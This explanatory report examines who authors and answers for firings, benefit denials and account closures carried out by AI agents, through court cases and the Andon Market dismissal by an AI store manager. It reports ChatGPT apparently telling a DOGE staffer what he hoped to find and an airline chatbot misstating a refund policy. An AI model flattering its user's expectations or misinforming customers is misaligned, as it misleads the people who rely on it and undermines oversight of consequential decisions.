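# Authorship and answerability when AI agents carry out firings, benefit denials and account closures

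## How an AI agent comes to carry out an institution's decision

Employers, public agencies, banks and online platforms make adverse decisions, which take something important away from a person or refuse to grant it. For example, an employer dismisses a worker, a welfare office denies a claim, or a bank closes an account. Until recently, a human official or manager did most of the thinking, while computers stored the files and did the arithmetic. Since about 2023, institutions have also been able to use AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for example by sending a notice or stopping a payment. With the right permissions, it can handle a case from the first piece of evidence to the final letter. The law and ethics of adverse decisions developed around human decision-makers, and it is not obvious how much of either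 applies to AI agents.

### Rule programs, scores and agents

Institutions automated parts of these decisions long before AI agents existed. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the software that public bodies use into five types. The first is the hand-coded system, which applies rules that programmers wrote in advance. Examples include Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which those states use to determine who qualifies for benefits. If an applicant's income exceeds the limit, the program always returns a refusal. Failures in these platforms typically came from wrongly coded rules, so an expert could hope to find the faulty line.

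A scoring tool learns a pattern from past records and returns a number. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each recorded factor a weight. A staff member reads the score and decides what to do; the score alone does not open an investigation.

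Agents can take that next step themselves. In the typology of Rystrøm and colleagues, agentic systems pursue complex and general goals, act with autonomy and affect their environment. Developers usually build them by adding tools and a control loop to a general-purpose language model. The model reads the situation, selects an action, receives the result and selects another. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a worker's lateness justifies dismissal gets a few paragraphs of text. If an employer connects the same model to the timesheets, the email account and the payroll system and instructs it to manage attendance, the result can be a dismissal.

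*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues thirty products that met four criteria. Each product had to work with little oversight and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. It also had to break a broad objective into smaller tasks, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Finally, it needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as look at them.

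Autonomy comes in degrees, and the Index adopts an existing scale that describes it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver must agree before the agent takes a consequential step, while an observer only watches. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, cautions that most agents are not fully autonomous and, like other works, treats autonomy as separate from capability. An institution chooses what an agent has permission to do, so it may let a mediocre agent execute decisions and allow a very capable one only to recommend them.

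### The six stages of a decision

An adverse decision has six stages: setting the rule, finding the facts, applying the rule to them, carrying out the result, telling the person, and hearing any objection. Three invented but ordinary examples are a shop worker who keeps arriving late, a claimant who applies for a disability benefit, and a bank customer whose transfers look like fraud. The table shows how people usually handle each stage, then what an agent with suitable access can do.

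| Stage | Dismissal | Benefit denial | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The owner wrote the attendance policy. An agent can draft one. | Legislators and agency officials wrote the eligibility rules. An agent works from them. | Compliance staff set the risk limits. An agent can propose new ones. |
| Finding the facts | A manager checked timesheets and asked the worker. An agent can do both by message. | A caseworker gathered medical and income records. An agent can request and summarise them. | Software flagged transfers and an analyst investigated. An agent can run the investigation. |
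| Applying the rule | The manager judged whether the lateness was bad enough. An agent can produce that judgement. | The caseworker, often with medical advice, judged whether the condition met the test. An agent can produce a finding. | The analyst judged whether the pattern was suspicious. An agent can produce a verdict. |
| Carrying out the result | The manager ended the employment. An agent can cancel shifts, pay and building access. | An official entered the refusal. An agent can enter it. | Bank staff froze and closed the account. An agent can do so through the bank's software. |
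| Telling the person | The manager spoke or wrote to the worker. An agent can write and send the message. | The agency posted a notice, often from a template. An agent can compose one for the case. | The bank sent a short letter. An agent can send it. |
| Hearing the objection | A more senior manager listened. An agent can answer the first reply. | A reviewing official, then a judge or tribunal, took the appeal. An agent can sort and answer early requests. | A complaints team replied. An agent can handle the complaint chat. |

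These are technical possibilities. Law, a union contract or plain caution may reserve any stage for a person.

Automatic refusal is the least novel ability in the table, since a hand-coded benefits platform could already refuse a claim, with caseworkers often reviewing only a sample of the outputs before they became final. Applying loose standards is newer. No simple rule captures "persistent" lateness or a "suspicious" pattern of transfers, and institutions used to need a person to interpret them. An agent can also run several stages together. When a manager collects the facts and a personnel officer prepares the letter, the officer has a chance to notice that the timesheets belong to somebody else. An agent that covers both stages removes this handover unless the institution deliberately puts one back. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the same difficulty in overseeing agents. When a system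 acts over time, they argue, responsibility shifts from single decisions to a continuing process, and it becomes harder to attribute an outcome to an individual. They conclude that institutions need people who can monitor an agent and intervene while it runs, because an inspection afterwards comes too late for some of its actions.

### The chain behind the letter

Five parties are involved in such a decision. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the general-purpose model. A software vendor turns the model into a product and connects it to personnel files or case records. The deploying institution (the employer, agency or bank) buys the product, writes the agent's instructions and decides which tools it may use. Inside the institution, an official or manager supervises the agent, approves its proposals, or perhaps is only named as the sender of its letters. The fifth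 party is the person the decision affects.

Control over the outcome is divided among the parties in this chain. Suppose an agent misreads a medical report and refuses a disability claim. The developer has never seen the claim, the vendor may know little about disability law, the agency cannot inspect the model's internal workings, and the caseworker saw a summary that presented the misreading as fact. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that when a decision appears discriminatory, it can be difficult to establish whether the fault lies in the training data, the model's design or the institution's instructions.

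Institutions usually rely on outside suppliers for AI agents. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 agents and found that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They could find no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. In the US federal government, contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed how the system came about, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An institution that wants to explain a refusal may therefore have to ask a company that has no duty to the person refused.

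The affected person sees very little of this. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of how governments write AI policy, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) observe that a benefits claimant sees the result as a notice or an appeal deadline. The instructions, tool calls, draft findings and approval stay in the records of the institution or its vendor, and only the last message is addressed to the claimant. That message may not mention AI. Most agents in the Index do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give notice of AI use and a chance to opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements while keeping those for human oversight and appeal.

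Some of AI's influence on a decision comes before any message is produced. The US Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is ready, so that staff can settle them quickly. Other models there flag claims for a second look because an error seems likely. A person still makes the decision, but Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that such tools shape outcomes before anyone reviews a case, because they determine which files are handled quickly and which are scrutinized.

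### How far agents decide in 2026

No official body publishes a count of the dismissals, benefit denials or account closures that AI agents have carried out. The available figures measure related things and need careful interpretation.

The fullest government source is the US federal AI inventory, a public list in which agencies describe each of their uses of AI. Das and colleagues counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. A single entry may cover a handful of decisions or millions. Many entries describe systems that are not yet in use. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a separate tally of the 2025 file, lists 1,040 deployed systems and 1,479 in pre-deployment. It puts 56 systems, counting all stages, under benefits processing.

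For 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the federal AI inventory, asked agencies whether each AI system could act without direct human involvement. More than 60% of entries answered no. The rest can't all be counted as autonomous, because agencies left many fields blank that year. The question was still the right one to ask, but OMB then removed it, and the list of fields in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has no equivalent. Agencies could choose "agentic AI" from a menu of techniques in 2025, but that shows only how engineers built a system, not whether anyone has to approve what it does.

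The inventory separately labels "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. Brookings counted 445 of these in 2025, or 12.3% of the total, but agencies apply the label themselves. Das and colleagues found that the Justice Department gave the same one-sentence explanation for why each of 32 uses that looked high-impact did not qualify. The sentence nearly copied the official definition, with "does not" added in front. An agency may be right when it says its AI only advises, but a sentence reused in every entry is weak evidence for that claim.

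The record is even thinner for the last stage, hearing the objection. OMB required an answer about appeals only for high-impact uses already in deployment. The percentages in Das and colleagues imply roughly 227 such uses, and the separate tally finds 16 systems with an established appeal process. Much of the gap comes from blank answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported almost half of all high-impact uses, has since completed its answers for most of them, so the consolidated file probably understates how many systems now have an appeal process.

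Private employers file no inventory, so the evidence comes from surveys. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of firms in the United States have at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Much of this is ordinary scheduling software without AI. The share is only 14% for tools that sanction poor performance, the category closest to dismissal. Among managers who use any of these tools, 28% complained that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and no other complaint was more common.

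Career websites have asked more direct questions, but of less representative samples. In July 2026 ResumeTemplates.com polled 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026) reports that 58% use AI to help decide firings and that 43% have at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, including 17% of all respondents who do so often or all the time. The poll included only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff, so the 43% can't be generalized to all managers. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (Gilman, 2025) reports on a Resume Builder survey from a year earlier that started from a wider group. About 60% of those managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, and 64% of that 60% used it for terminations, which is about 38%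 of all the managers surveyed. That survey measured how many managers sought advice from AI about terminations, not how many had an agent carry them out.

Hiring offers the clearest sign that AI carries out decisions itself. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon) reports that in a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by another career site, 65% said AI automatically rejects applicants before any human review. But rejecting an applicant is legally and emotionally easier than firing an employee, and the software may be a simple filter. Dismissals by agents are still rare enough to make the news, and even then it can be unclear who made the decision. After a worker was dismissed in August 2026 from Andon Market, an experimental San Francisco shop with an AI manager, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) said the agent recommended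 the dismissal and humans carried it out, while *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (KQED, 2026) attributed the decision to the agent.

The best public record of account closures is the European Union's Digital Services Act database, where online platforms file a statement for each restriction they impose and indicate whether they automated it. The form does not distinguish AI agents from older classifiers. Banks have no comparable public register.

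AI advice is common in adverse decisions, and unreviewed decisions happen in at least some workplaces, but the number of decisions that agents execute is unknown. Even with a better count, a dismissed worker couldn't tell from a manager's signature whether the manager weighed the case or never opened it. This leaves open who the human author of the decision is, meaning the person who had authority over it, knew its grounds, judged them and could have decided otherwise. A US court has already faced a version of this problem in a dispute over cancelled humanities grants. It can also be unclear what reason the affected person can contest. If the dismissal letter mentions lateness but the agent's output was in fact based on a record of sick leave, the worker could successfully dispute the lateness and still be out of a job.

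## When a machine's output counts as the institution's decision

When someone challenges a letter that a machine wrote, a court may first have to settle whether the institution made a decision. A person can often appeal only against a decision, and an institution that has made one may be unable to take it back. Judges have approached this problem very differently. In Australia in 2018, the tax office escaped the consequences of a letter its own software had produced. In New York in 2026, the US government tried to blame ChatGPT for the way it had classified grants before cancelling them, and the judge rejected the excuse.

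### The tax letter that no official read

The Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Federal Court decided in 2018. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office sent him a bill for A$1,156,787.72. About A$821,000 of this was tax, and the rest was the general interest charge, which builds up on late payments. The tax commissioner can remit (cancel) some or all of the charge, and Pintarich's accountant asked for a full remission.

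The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he could pay by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing so that he could take them to his bank.

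Celantano typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter and sent it from another location. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation appeared at the bottom. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money, and he paid on time. A few weeks later the office told his accountant that it was still considering the interest. It then demanded about A$345,000 more, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the charge.

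Pintarich argued that the December letter was a decision to cancel the interest, so the office had already used its power and had nothing left to decide in 2016. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that one payment would settle the whole account, but he lost the appeal by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit the charge requires both a mental process in which an official reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had never made up his mind about the interest. He wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than A$75,000, and he kept working on the request for months afterwards. Nobody else had considered it. The majority took this two-part test from an earlier refugee case in which the parties had argued only about the outward act. The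 majority also accepted that the test might not suit every legal issue.

They also conceded that the result might seem unfair and that people might feel unable to rely on official letters. They answered that the facts were "quite unusual" and would not recur very often. An agency that wanted to disown a letter would usually need evidence that the letter was not based on any conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to cancel the interest, whatever he believed, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets the wrong text back and signs it without checking, and who cannot later say that the letter was not a decision. Kerr also pointed out that the tax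 office accepted that the letter recorded a real decision about the payment date and disowned only the part about interest.

Australian law also sometimes allows a public body to treat a seriously flawed decision as void and make it again. The office chose not to rely on this to correct its mistake, perhaps because it would have had to accept that the letter was at least an attempt at a decision and then identify a legal error in it. The argument that won required only evidence of what Celantano had been thinking.

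Kerr thought that the majority's picture of decision-making might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for decisions in bulk. He doubted that such disputes would stay rare, and AI agents strengthen that doubt. With a template system, the letter differs from what the official thinks only by mistake. When an agent handles a whole case, the official may have no view of it, because the institution bought the agent to save officials the work of forming one. The evidence that the majority expected an agency to need would also be easy to find, because the agent's log would show that nobody had opened the file.

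### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, books and museum projects. Congress gave the power to award its grants to a chairperson, who must normally hear an expert council's recommendation first. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received notices that their grants, together worth more than $100 million, had been cancelled. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon held on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the right to free speech and the guarantee of equal protection, and that the people responsible for them had no authority to make them.

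Those people were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants. NEH staff had already rated the agency's recent grants by how closely they related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and other themes the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he used ChatGPT on those the staff had marked as not applicable.

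Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet, always with the same prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that even a very slight connection could count. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and an edition of ancient Roman laws. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox hoped to find and supplied it, but her ruling does not depend on that guess.

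Nobody looked beyond the thin input. Asked whether he and Fox had read the grant applications, Cavanaugh replied, "We did not." They had not looked at project websites either, and relied on the spreadsheet description, the grant's size and whether any money was left to take back. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. By McMahon's count, 1,057 grants were lost solely because this process had linked them to DEI.

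The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the resulting lists without being told that ChatGPT had helped to write them. On 1 April he emailed Fox asking him to spare the projects whose entries showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the notices, signed them "/s/ Michael McDonald" with his permission, and sent them from outside the agency's official email system. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and he agreed that several of ChatGPT's explanations did not hold up. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

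Grant holders could not have learned any of this from their notices. One version said that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that the agency was moving its funds in a new direction. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. In court, the government at first produced only 27 documents, none about AI tools. McMahon ordered a fuller search because US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time (the Chenery rule) and need to see the material behind them. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT came to light.

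### Why the judge would not let the government blame ChatGPT

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the sorting. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the test that each grant had to pass, and then adopted the answers wholesale. Courts sanction lawyers who file briefs full of AI-invented citations even if the lawyers blame the AI, and she compared the government's argument to theirs.

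McMahon's reasoning covers ChatGPT's output as well as the prompt Fox typed. The prompt did not mention race, religion or sex, but Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid sorting by them, and it sorted by them in hundreds of cases. One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT classed the grant as DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. McMahon treated this as a racial classification by the government, although ChatGPT had made it.

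However, the case is an imperfect test of that point. Fox had already run his own keyword search for terms such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay", and he testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary because it focused on a single race. A court could read the ruling narrowly, as holding the government responsible for a classification that its own employee had endorsed.

The finding about authority would stand even if Fox had never used AI. Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. Fox and Cavanaugh nevertheless chose the grants, overruled the chairman and sent the notices. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that they had no legal effect. She ordered the government to rescind them.

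ChatGPT was a tool in this process, not an agent. It returned a line of text for each description, and people compiled the lists and sent the letters, so McMahon did not have to consider a system that cancels a grant by itself.

Her ruling may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, records that the government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The case was still open in late August. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) explains that the scholarly associations that sued have a separate appeal, over the closure of NEH offices and programs.

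### Where the two approaches part

In both cases the official named on the letter had decided nothing. There was no evidence that the Deputy Commissioner had considered Pintarich's interest, and McDonald did not choose which grants to cancel. The Australian majority found no one else who had reached a conclusion and held that there was no decision. McMahon found two people who had reached one, but neither had the power to act on it.

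Some of this contrast comes from differences in the facts. Fox and Cavanaugh got the result they wanted, so the grant cancellations would probably satisfy the Australian requirement of a mental process, whereas Celantano never intended to write off the interest. Pintarich also wanted to hold the tax office to a favourable letter, while the grant holders wanted to undo a harmful one.

The approaches would still lead to different results in a case where no human had reached a conclusion. Under the Australian test, an institution can disown a machine's output by proving that nobody thought about it, so inattention becomes a defence. On McMahon's reasoning, an institution that chooses a machine, instructs it and uses its output has to accept that output as its own. She also counted the lack of any meaningful review against the government.

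### A benefit that stops overnight

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI agent review disability claims overnight. The agent misreads a doctor's report, finds a claimant fit for work, stops the payments and sends a notice in a senior official's name. No one on staff knows about it until the claimant phones.

On the Australian majority's test, this is probably not a decision. The notice is an outward act, but no official has reached a conclusion about this claimant. A manager's approval of the agent's instructions months earlier would probably not be enough, because the Federal Court of Australia looked for a conclusion on the particular request. The majority did not even accept Celantano's decision about the payment date as a decision about the interest.

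This could help the claimant, who can argue that if nobody decided to end the benefit, the entitlement continues and the agency owes the missed payments. But where the right of appeal depends on a decision, the appeal body may be unable to hear the case, and the claimant would need to ask a court for a declaration instead. The agency could also argue that nobody made a decision when the mistake was in someone's favour. If the agent wrongly cancelled a debt, the agency could demand the money years later, much as the tax office did.

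Kerr's test gives a more natural answer. The notice counts as a decision because the agency reviews claims this way every night and anyone who received the notice would take it for one. But Kerr relied on Celantano's legal authority to cancel the interest, and an agent has no legal authority of its own.

Under McMahon's reasoning, the agency would be responsible, since it chose the agent, wrote the instructions and set the test for fitness to work. However, Fox put ChatGPT's answers into a list and acted on them, whereas here nobody has seen the agent's finding, so nobody has adopted it. An agency could argue that this distinguishes the case. The argument looks weak, because an agency that connects an agent to its payment system has accepted the results in advance, but McMahon did not have to rule on it. Her reasoning also would not make the stopped payment lawful. If the statute gives the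 decision to a particular official, the agency might be responsible for an act it had no power to carry out in this way.

### Borrowed authority, from officials to computers

Governments faced a similar problem long before computers, because ministers cannot read every file that goes out in their name. The leading English case is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food company's factory during the Second World War, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, held that the official's decision was legally the minister's own. He reasoned that ministers had too many functions to perform them all in person, and that they answered to Parliament for the officials they chose, including for leaving important work to someone too junior.

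The Carltona principle attributes one person's decision to another. In Carltona, a responsible official had considered the factory. If no official has considered the disability claim, there is no decision to attribute, even though the volume of work is a reason to extend the principle to the overnight agent and a minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad agent, just as for choosing a bad official.

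Some legislatures have passed deeming statutes, which treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. Kerr mentioned a similar provision for the registration of business names. The majority cited no such provision for the interest charge that Pintarich owed.

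In Australia, a deeming statute would make the stopped payment in the overnight case count as the department head's decision, even though no person had thought about it, so the claimant would have something to appeal. But the statute does not guarantee that anyone has checked the medical report. Legislators also wrote these provisions for programs that apply fixed rules. The Australian act requires the program to be under the department head's control, and it is debatable whether an agent that chooses its own steps would meet that condition.

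### A score that is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a different version of the problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the banks made the decisions.

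The court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to seek an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

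EU data protection law applies special safeguards when no human is involved, whereas in Pintarich's Australian case the absence of human thought meant that there was no decision. An agent that stops a benefit overnight would be a straightforward example of what the EU safeguards cover. The SCHUFA ruling matters more if the agency asks an official to approve the agent's findings each morning. If the official almost always agrees, a claimant could argue that the agent's recommendation was the real decision. It is unclear how often the official would have to disagree to defeat that argument, because the court did not quantify "strongly".

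### Paying for a chatbot's mistake

An institution may also have to pay for what its software tells people when no decision is involved. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who consulted the airline's chatbot after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy.

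Moffatt and Pintarich had much the same complaint. Each relied on a computer-generated message about money and then learned that the institution would not honour it. Moffatt won because the tribunal asked only whether Air Canada had carelessly misled a customer, so it did not need to find that anybody there had decided anything. Pintarich might have had a comparable argument. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement others have relied on. He then tried to add both, but the court refused because the tax office might have brought different evidence if he had raised them at trial. Kerr agreed that it was too late, though he thought the arguments had potential merit.

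For the claimant whose benefit stopped overnight, a claim like Moffatt's would be a poor substitute for an appeal. Such a claim concerns misleading information and leads to compensation, not a new review of the medical evidence. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, from an airline that had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

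## What makes a person the author of a decision and not only its signatory

A court can hold an agency to a letter that nobody there thought about. The ruling establishes which institution is responsible for the letter, but the person who lost a job or a benefit may still want to know who decided the case. The name at the bottom is a poor guide. Michael McDonald allowed his name to go on the humanities grant notices without knowing that ChatGPT had helped pick the grants. He was the signatory, meaning the person whose name is on the decision. An adverse decision may have a signatory but no author, because a person has to meet four conditions to be its author.

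### Four conditions

Authority is the recognised right to make the decision for the institution. Suppose an employer hires a consultant to advise on attendance. The consultant reads the timesheets, interviews a worker who keeps arriving late and concludes that dismissal is justified. Then, using a login left unrestricted by mistake, the consultant ends the contract and emails the letter. The consultant knew the grounds, weighed them and could have chosen differently, and certainly deserves blame if the dismissal was wrong. But the employer had asked for advice, and access to the personnel software did not give the consultant the right to dismiss anyone. If the employer lets the letter stand without reading the file, the employer supplies the authority but has not weighed the grounds, so the dismissal still has no single author.

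Knowledge of the grounds means knowing which facts and which rule produced the result. Suppose an agent is instructed to manage attendance and also to reduce the wage bill. It selects the late workers with the highest hourly pay and sends a manager a summary of one worker's lateness. The manager is free to refuse, but reads the summary carefully, finds the lateness serious and approves the dismissal. The agent did not refer colleagues who were just as late but earned less. The manager judged the lateness honestly, but did not know that the agent had singled out this worker because of pay. To meet the condition, the manager would need to know what the agent was looking for and what it left out of the summary, but would not need to understand the model's internal workings.

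Judgment means deciding whether the grounds are good enough. A manager with full authority, a complete and accurate file and the freedom to refuse can read all of it and still not exercise judgment, if they click "approve" because the agent recommended dismissal and it is nearly six o'clock. The managers in Gilman, who asked AI about terminations, may or may not have exercised judgment. Some might have tested the answer against what they knew of the worker, while others might simply have wanted an answer. It helps to ask whether the manager can name a fact that would have changed the result. Taking advice does not rule out authorship. Managers rely on doctors to tell them whether someone can lift heavy boxes, but they still have to decide whether a worker who can't lift them should lose the job.

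The remaining condition is the power to decide otherwise. A manager may have the authority to dismiss a worker, have read the file and sincerely agree that the worker should go, but the personnel software will end the contract at midnight whatever the manager enters. In that case the manager did not bring about the dismissal, despite agreeing with it.

Philosophers have disputed this condition more than the others. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that somebody else will force him to do it if he wavers. He never wavers, so the other person never intervenes. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. By the same reasoning, a manager who dismisses a worker can deserve blame even if the software would have overridden a refusal.

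Frankfurt's example is a good reason to leave alternatives out of a definition of blame, but authorship has a different use. A worker looks for the author of a dismissal partly to find someone who, if persuaded, could have changed the result, and no argument to this manager could have saved the job. The power to change a result also comes in degrees. An official with a "reject" button has less of it if they get only two minutes per file and a supervisor queries every rejection.

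### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened Andon Market in April 2026 to test whether an AI agent could run a business with little human help. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company gave the agent, named Luna, a corporate card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but Andon Labs employs them. According to Fortune (2026), the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and the company promised at the launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but qualified the promise with "For now."

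Luna also wrote the employee handbook, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. By this time, Andon Labs said, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

Accounts differ on what Luna did about the lateness in the meantime. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and did not comment on the other 11. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. Both accounts could be true if Luna issued warnings for some of the late arrivals and ignored the rest.

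There were other complaints besides lateness. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna approved a snack run on the company card, then cancelled it, but the worker went anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs staff eventually intervened, telling Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the policy but proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. After a staff member pointed out that the worker had already had warnings, Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions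 and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised them to break the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it.

The reports disagree about the model behind Luna. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. The Star's version is probably safer, because it quotes the post that Andon Labs published about the dismissal on 14 August.

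### Who decided it

The company wrote in that post that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but applying the four conditions leads to a less dramatic conclusion.

| Condition | Luna | The staff member who prompted it | Andon Labs, through its reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None to end a contract | Unknown | Yes, as the employer |
| Knowledge of the grounds | Incomplete until staff stepped in | Knew of the lateness, the policy and the earlier warnings | Had access to everything |
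| Judgment | Weighed the history against the policy, but only when told to | Asked a leading question | Probable, though nobody has published the review |
| Power to decide otherwise | Could recommend something else | Could have left the matter alone | Yes |

Luna fairly clearly lacked the authority to dismiss anyone. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, lists product orders and changes to staff schedules among the things the agent approves without asking a human first. Dismissals were different because Andon Labs kept the employment contracts and the final decision. The company could in principle give up that control too, but it is doubtful that permission alone would give Luna the authority. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that the law attaches duties to a manager's power over other people, and that an AI manager is not viable if it cannot fulfil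 them.

Whether Luna exercised judgment is harder to say. Luna moved from a warning to dismissal after hearing about earlier warnings. A human manager might have done the same, so the change doesn't by itself show that Luna was just giving staff what they wanted. But staff had already asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", and that wording encourages the answer no.

Andon Labs ran the same scenario three times on each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four of the models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a follow-up test, the older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would agree with Luna and weaker ones would hesitate, but three runs per model is weak evidence for a ranking. Because the scenario stayed the same, the test also can't show how much the leading question affected the recommendations,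 and a rerun with a neutral question would have been more informative. The replays show that the recommendation depended partly on which model the company had installed, and nobody had chosen that model with this worker in mind.

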